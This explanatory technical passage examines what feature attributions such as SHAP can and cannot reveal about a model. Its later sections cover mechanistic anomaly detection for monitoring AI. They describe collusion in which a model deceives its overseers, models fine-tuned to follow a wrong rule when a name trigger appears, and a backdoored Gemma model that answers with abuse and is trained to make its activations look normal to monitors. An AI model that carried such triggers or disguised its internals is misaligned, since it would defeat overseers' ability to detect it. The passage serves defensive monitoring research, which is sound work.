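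A method suited to finding circuits can also estimate the effects of single components poorly. Zhang and Wang tested interaction-aware backpropagation, a method designed for finding circuits, on the effects of single components. Its errors were significantly larger than those of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

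## What can be inferred from an attribution

An applicant whose income has an attribution of zero cannot conclude from this alone that earning more would not change her credit score. Similarly, an engineer who sees unusual attributions in a deployed model cannot conclude from them alone that the model is reaching its answers in an unusual way.

### From an attribution to a change in the input

In the running example, where X is 0, 3 or 6, three very different functions have the same output and the same attribution at x0 = 3.

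| Function | Output at 3 | Attribution at 3 | Output at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 − x | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Raising the input from 3 to 6 raises the output of x, lowers the output of 6 − x and leaves the constant unchanged. We can still infer from the attribution of 0 that replacing the 3 with a random draw doesn't change the output on average. Since f(3) = 3, this means that f(0) + f(6) = 6, which is one equation with two unknowns.

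The applicant's mistake also appears in published research. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that some eligibility criteria "had no effect on the hazard ratio", a measure of patients' survival.

The sign of an attribution can also differ from the sign of the slope. The identity function has an attribution of −3 at x0 = 0, yet raising the input raises the output. For a linear function, dividing the attribution by x0 minus the input's mean gives the slope, except at the mean, where both are zero. For nonlinear functions this is unreliable. At x0 = 3.5, x² has an attribution of −2.75, and dividing by 0.5 gives −5.5, but the slope is 7.

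### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, prove that no rule for reading attributions can solve this problem in general. They imagine a user who wants to choose between two descriptions of a model near x0, for example that the output rises with income or that it falls. The user sees only the attributions and may apply any rule to them, including one that involves flipping a coin. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

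- The attribution method is complete and linear. "Linear" has a special meaning here: if the model is a sum of functions of one input each, an input's attribution is the same as it would be for its own function alone.
- The input can vary continuously around x0, and some of the data lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include every function that fits one of the descriptions near x0 and consists of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size, built from the common ReLU units, meet this condition, but linear models do not.

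Sensitivity is the probability that the rule returns "falls" when the output falls, and specificity is the probability that it returns "rises" when the output rises. Both are measured on the model where the rule does worst. By the theorem, their sum is at most 1. Flipping a coin achieves a sum of 1, and so does always returning "rises".

We can reproduce the proof with the running example. Suppose f equals x between 2 and 4, and f(0) = 0. The attribution at 3 is then 2 − f(6)/3, so we can give it any value by choosing f(6). Setting f(6) = 0 makes it 2. Now suppose instead that f equals 6 − x between 2 and 4, and f(0) = 6. The attribution at 3 is then −f(6)/3, and setting f(6) = −6 also makes it 2. The first function rises at 3 and the second falls, but their attributions are equal, so any rule that uses only the attribution must give the same answer for both.

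The held and averaged attributions are linear in this sense but, as the order at (6, 5) showed, not complete, so the theorem as stated does not cover them. Its proof still applies to them under marginal resampling. The proof uses only additive functions, and it uses completeness only to show that each input's attribution is the output of that input's own function minus that function's average output. The held and averaged attributions both have this value for additive functions under marginal resampling. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional resampling but say it would need a different proof.

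SHAP is both complete and linear, so *The Attribution Impossibility* is wrong to describe the theorem as proof that the two properties cannot coexist.

The three functions in the table do have different slopes at x0 (1, −1 and 0). Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always detect whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in an input, and that complete and linear methods cannot. This guarantee does not extend to larger changes, such as a £10,000 rise in income.

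### Typical models

The theorem concerns the worst model in a large class, and attributions may be more reliable for trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a simple family of functions, axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that the attribution and the slope at x0 = 1 have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. For example, if a = 1, n = 2 and X is equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8, the slope is 1 and the attribution is −0.64.

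The result requires Xⁿ to average between 1/2 and 1. The proof also assumes that X averages 0, a condition missing from the statement of the result. Without it, the result can fail. For example, if X averages 0.75 and X² averages 0.6, the signs disagree only about 4% of the time.

They also ran experiments on three sets of images and five tables of data, including credit applications and chess positions. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and computed attributions for 20 examples. They then varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. They tested whether the attributions could predict if raising the input would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local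 methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. Varying the inputs by between 1% and 50% of their range gave similar results.

The results for direction are weaker evidence than they look. The rule in that task was to predict an increase whenever the attribution exceeded a threshold. Even for a linear model, a threshold of zero would be right only about half the time if the inputs were spread evenly around their means, because a below-average input with a positive slope has a negative attribution. The rule may therefore have discarded useful information in the attributions. Integrated gradients generally did better when each input's baseline was its minimum rather than its mean, which fits this explanation. With the minimum as the baseline, the attribution in a linear model has the same sign as the slope, because no input is below its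 minimum. The results for sensitivity avoid this problem because the rule in that task used only the size of the attribution.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question and running the model to answer it. To find out how a higher income would change an applicant's score, the bank can enter the higher income. Questions about many inputs at once take far more runs, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose we want to know whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs do. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

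### Knowing more about the model

One response to the theorem is to change the attribution method. *VARSHAP* (2025) proposes a local attribution based on the variance of the output, so that a model's behaviour far from x0 does not affect the result. This removes the comparison with the whole dataset, which is the purpose of attribution under resampling.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what we must already know about a model to learn anything from an attribution. They start with all the models that fit our prior knowledge and give the observed output at x0. An explanation is informative if it rules out some of the outputs these models could give on a random sample of other inputs.

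By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and even for sums of one-input trees, where each SHAP value equals the one-input attribution. An attribution determines only an average, and a deep enough tree can produce any outputs on a finite sample, then adjust its outputs between the sampled inputs to keep that average the same. This argument requires continuous data. In the running example, the data contain only two other values, so f(0) + f(6) = 6 is a real constraint.

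SHAP becomes informative if the trees have depth at most K. Such a tree has at most 2ᴷ different outputs, so when the sample is large enough, the tree cannot restore the average elsewhere. But an explanation counts as informative if it rules out even one pattern of outputs, so the user may still not know whether the output rises or falls.

They prove a related result for correlated inputs. If two inputs are always equal, nothing can be inferred from marginal SHAP values about a model's outputs on the data, at least for functions that are constant on the cells of a grid and average zero. For example, the earlier functions x and 11x − 10y agree on such data but have very different attributions.

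Günther and colleagues think that uninformative explanations may be less of a problem in exploratory work and debugging than in legal or safety-critical settings. This difference is relevant to a common defence of SHAP, that it has "contributed to significant discoveries in science, engineering, and business". *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) quotes this defence while arguing that SHAP scores mislead. The defence could be true even if individual attributions are unreliable, because a scientist can test what an attribution suggests, but an applicant who changes jobs because of one doesn't have that safeguard.

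### From unusual attributions to unusual reasoning

MacLeod and colleagues were interested in attributions partly as a way to monitor AI systems. Suppose we compute attributions on data where people have thoroughly checked a model's behaviour, and after deployment the attribution to one input is a little higher and the attribution to another is a little lower. MacLeod and colleagues point out that we cannot infer from this alone whether the model is still safe, because a useful model has to cope with some changes in its data.

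The identity function shows both ways the inference can fail. If a wholesale customer orders 12 items, the attribution relative to the original customers is 9, three times the largest attribution in the original data, although the function has not changed. If the function is changed from x to 6 − x, the attribution at 3 remains 0, although the output now falls as x rises.

They suggest looking instead for new interactions that are "qualitatively different" from anything in the earlier data. Their example is collusion, in which a model deceives its overseers. Collusion might appear as a surprising interaction between parts of the model that reason about the outcomes people will check.

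The product xy shows how this could work. Suppose the trusted data are the earlier rows in which y always equals x, where the interaction terms are 3, −6 and 3. For a new input (6, 0), the averaged attributions are 9 for x and −9 for y, and both values occur in the trusted data. The interaction is −15, far outside its earlier range, so it shows that the new input differs from the trusted data when the single-input attributions do not.

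However, the function is still a product, and only the combination of inputs is new. An unusual interaction, like an unusual attribution, can therefore arise without any change in the function. The proposal works best when two inputs had no interaction anywhere in the trusted data. If the function is additive, their interaction stays at zero however extreme the inputs become, so a nonzero interaction shows that the function is not additive.

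### A test on "quirky" language models

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, aims to flag outputs that a model produces by an unusual internal process, without requiring a full understanding of that process. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested whether attributions are useful for this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025).

Two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, were fine-tuned on questions about subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name, and to follow a rule that is sometimes wrong when it contained a "Bob-like" name. An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by detecting that "Alice" was absent. The new version used 16 names of each type, which made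 detection harder on most of the datasets.

The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with twelve new Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. A good detector would treat the harder questions and new names as harmless but flag the use of Bob's rule.

Johnston and colleagues computed attributions with attribution patching, the gradient method described earlier. For each attention head, they estimated how much the difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No" would change if the head's activation were replaced with its mean. This gave a list of numbers for each layer. They scored how unusual each list was in two main ways. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the list is from the average of the trusted examples, allowing for their usual spread and correlations. The local outlier factor compares how isolated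 the list is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. They also scored the activations themselves in these ways.

The results are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a random anomalous example gets a higher score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Anomaly score | Activations | Attributions |
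|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.850 |
| Mistral 7B | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.827 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.730 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.639 |

Attributions were about as good as activations on Mistral and worse on Llama. The small differences on Mistral mean little. In an earlier report on the project, EleutherAI gave Mahalanobis scores for Mistral of 0.871 for activations and 0.805 for attributions, the opposite order from the table.

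The averages also hide large differences between subjects. Averaged over all the detectors, scores on Llama were between 0.89 and 0.97 on the five arithmetic datasets but between 0.42 and 0.53 on the other five. Low scores on Llama generally occurred where the model had not learned to treat the two types of name very differently.

One dataset of science questions illustrates the warning from MacLeod and colleagues. Over 99% of the correct answers were "true" among the easy questions and "false" among the hard ones. This change is harmless, but it may well alter attributions to a difference between "Yes" and "No". Mistral's average score on this dataset was 0.52.

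Johnston and colleagues also compared the detectors' scores across datasets and layers. The correlation was 0.97 between the two activation detectors, but 0.60 between the Mahalanobis detector on activations and the local outlier factor on attributions. In several cases where activations did no better than chance, attributions did modestly better, and the reverse was much less common. Activation and attribution detectors therefore tend to succeed on different tasks, but these correlations don't measure whether they flag different examples within a task.

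Combining activations and attributions did not help overall. For Mistral, EleutherAI reports 0.850 when the detector received both and 0.843 when the researchers averaged the two anomaly scores, compared with 0.871 for activations alone. On questions where Alice's and Bob's answers differ, giving the detector both helped slightly, with 0.869 against 0.856. Detectors that could also use unlabelled test examples did better, and activations still outperformed attributions, with 0.936 against 0.840 for the best attribution method.

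These experiments do not test the proposal to look for new interactions. Johnston and colleagues estimated the effect of each head separately, so no feature measured the joint effect of two heads. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlations between attributions, but it does not measure interactions between heads. The experiments also used gradients and mean replacement instead of resampling. The results are evidence about a low-compute approximation to single-component attributions, on models trained to misbehave in a simple way.

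### Attributing outputs to trusted examples

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports some better results, but its similarly named method attributes an output to trusted examples instead of to parts of the input. The method makes many small random changes to the model's parameters and records how the model's error changes on a new input and on each trusted example. For the new input, it treats the model's original answer as correct. If the errors rise and fall together, the model probably handles the new input in the same way as the trusted ones. A weak correlation suggests an anomaly.

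The method has been tested on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger activates. One version of Gemma 2 2B, for example, answered with abuse if the user's biography indicated a software engineer. On this version, the method had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best detector based on activations. On another version, trained to make its activations look normal, the method scored 1.000 and the activation detectors scored between 0.365 and 0.910.

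These results are not evidence for input attributions, which the experiments did not include. The impossibility proof gives a reason to doubt that input attributions would resist such disguise, because it constructs models that combine any chosen behaviour near an input with any chosen attribution. Keenan and colleagues note that their method needs much more computation than activation detectors and also requires a set of examples on which people trust the model's reasoning, not just its answers.

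### Heuristic estimates for single inputs

MacLeod and colleagues mention another possible use of their decomposition, which they had not yet worked out. The Alignment Research Center developed cumulant propagation to estimate the average output of a circuit made of additions and multiplications. The method passes averages and covariances from each step to the next instead of running the circuit on samples. To estimate the average of a product, it multiplies the averages of the two factors and adds the factors' covariance. Since tracking every covariance would take too much computation, the method treats most pairs of values as independent.

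To detect anomalies this way, we would find a set of covariances that accounts for the model's low error on trusted data, then use the same set to estimate its error on a new input. A high estimate would mark the input as anomalous. But a covariance is an average over many inputs, so the method needs a counterpart for a single one, and the interaction term provides it. For any two quantities a and b,

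ab = E[ab] + E[b](a − E[a]) + E[a](b − E[b]) + I(a, b)

where I(a, b) = (a − E[a])(b − E[b]) − Cov(a, b). If we track the covariance of a and b, we keep I(a, b), and if we treat them as independent, we drop it.

Dropping pairs in this way could hide the interactions that matter. In the running example, order size and price are independent, so their covariance is zero and omitting it leaves the estimate of the average bill exact. But for the order at (6, 5), dropping the interaction gives an estimate of 6 + 6 + 9 = 21 pounds, while the actual bill is 30.
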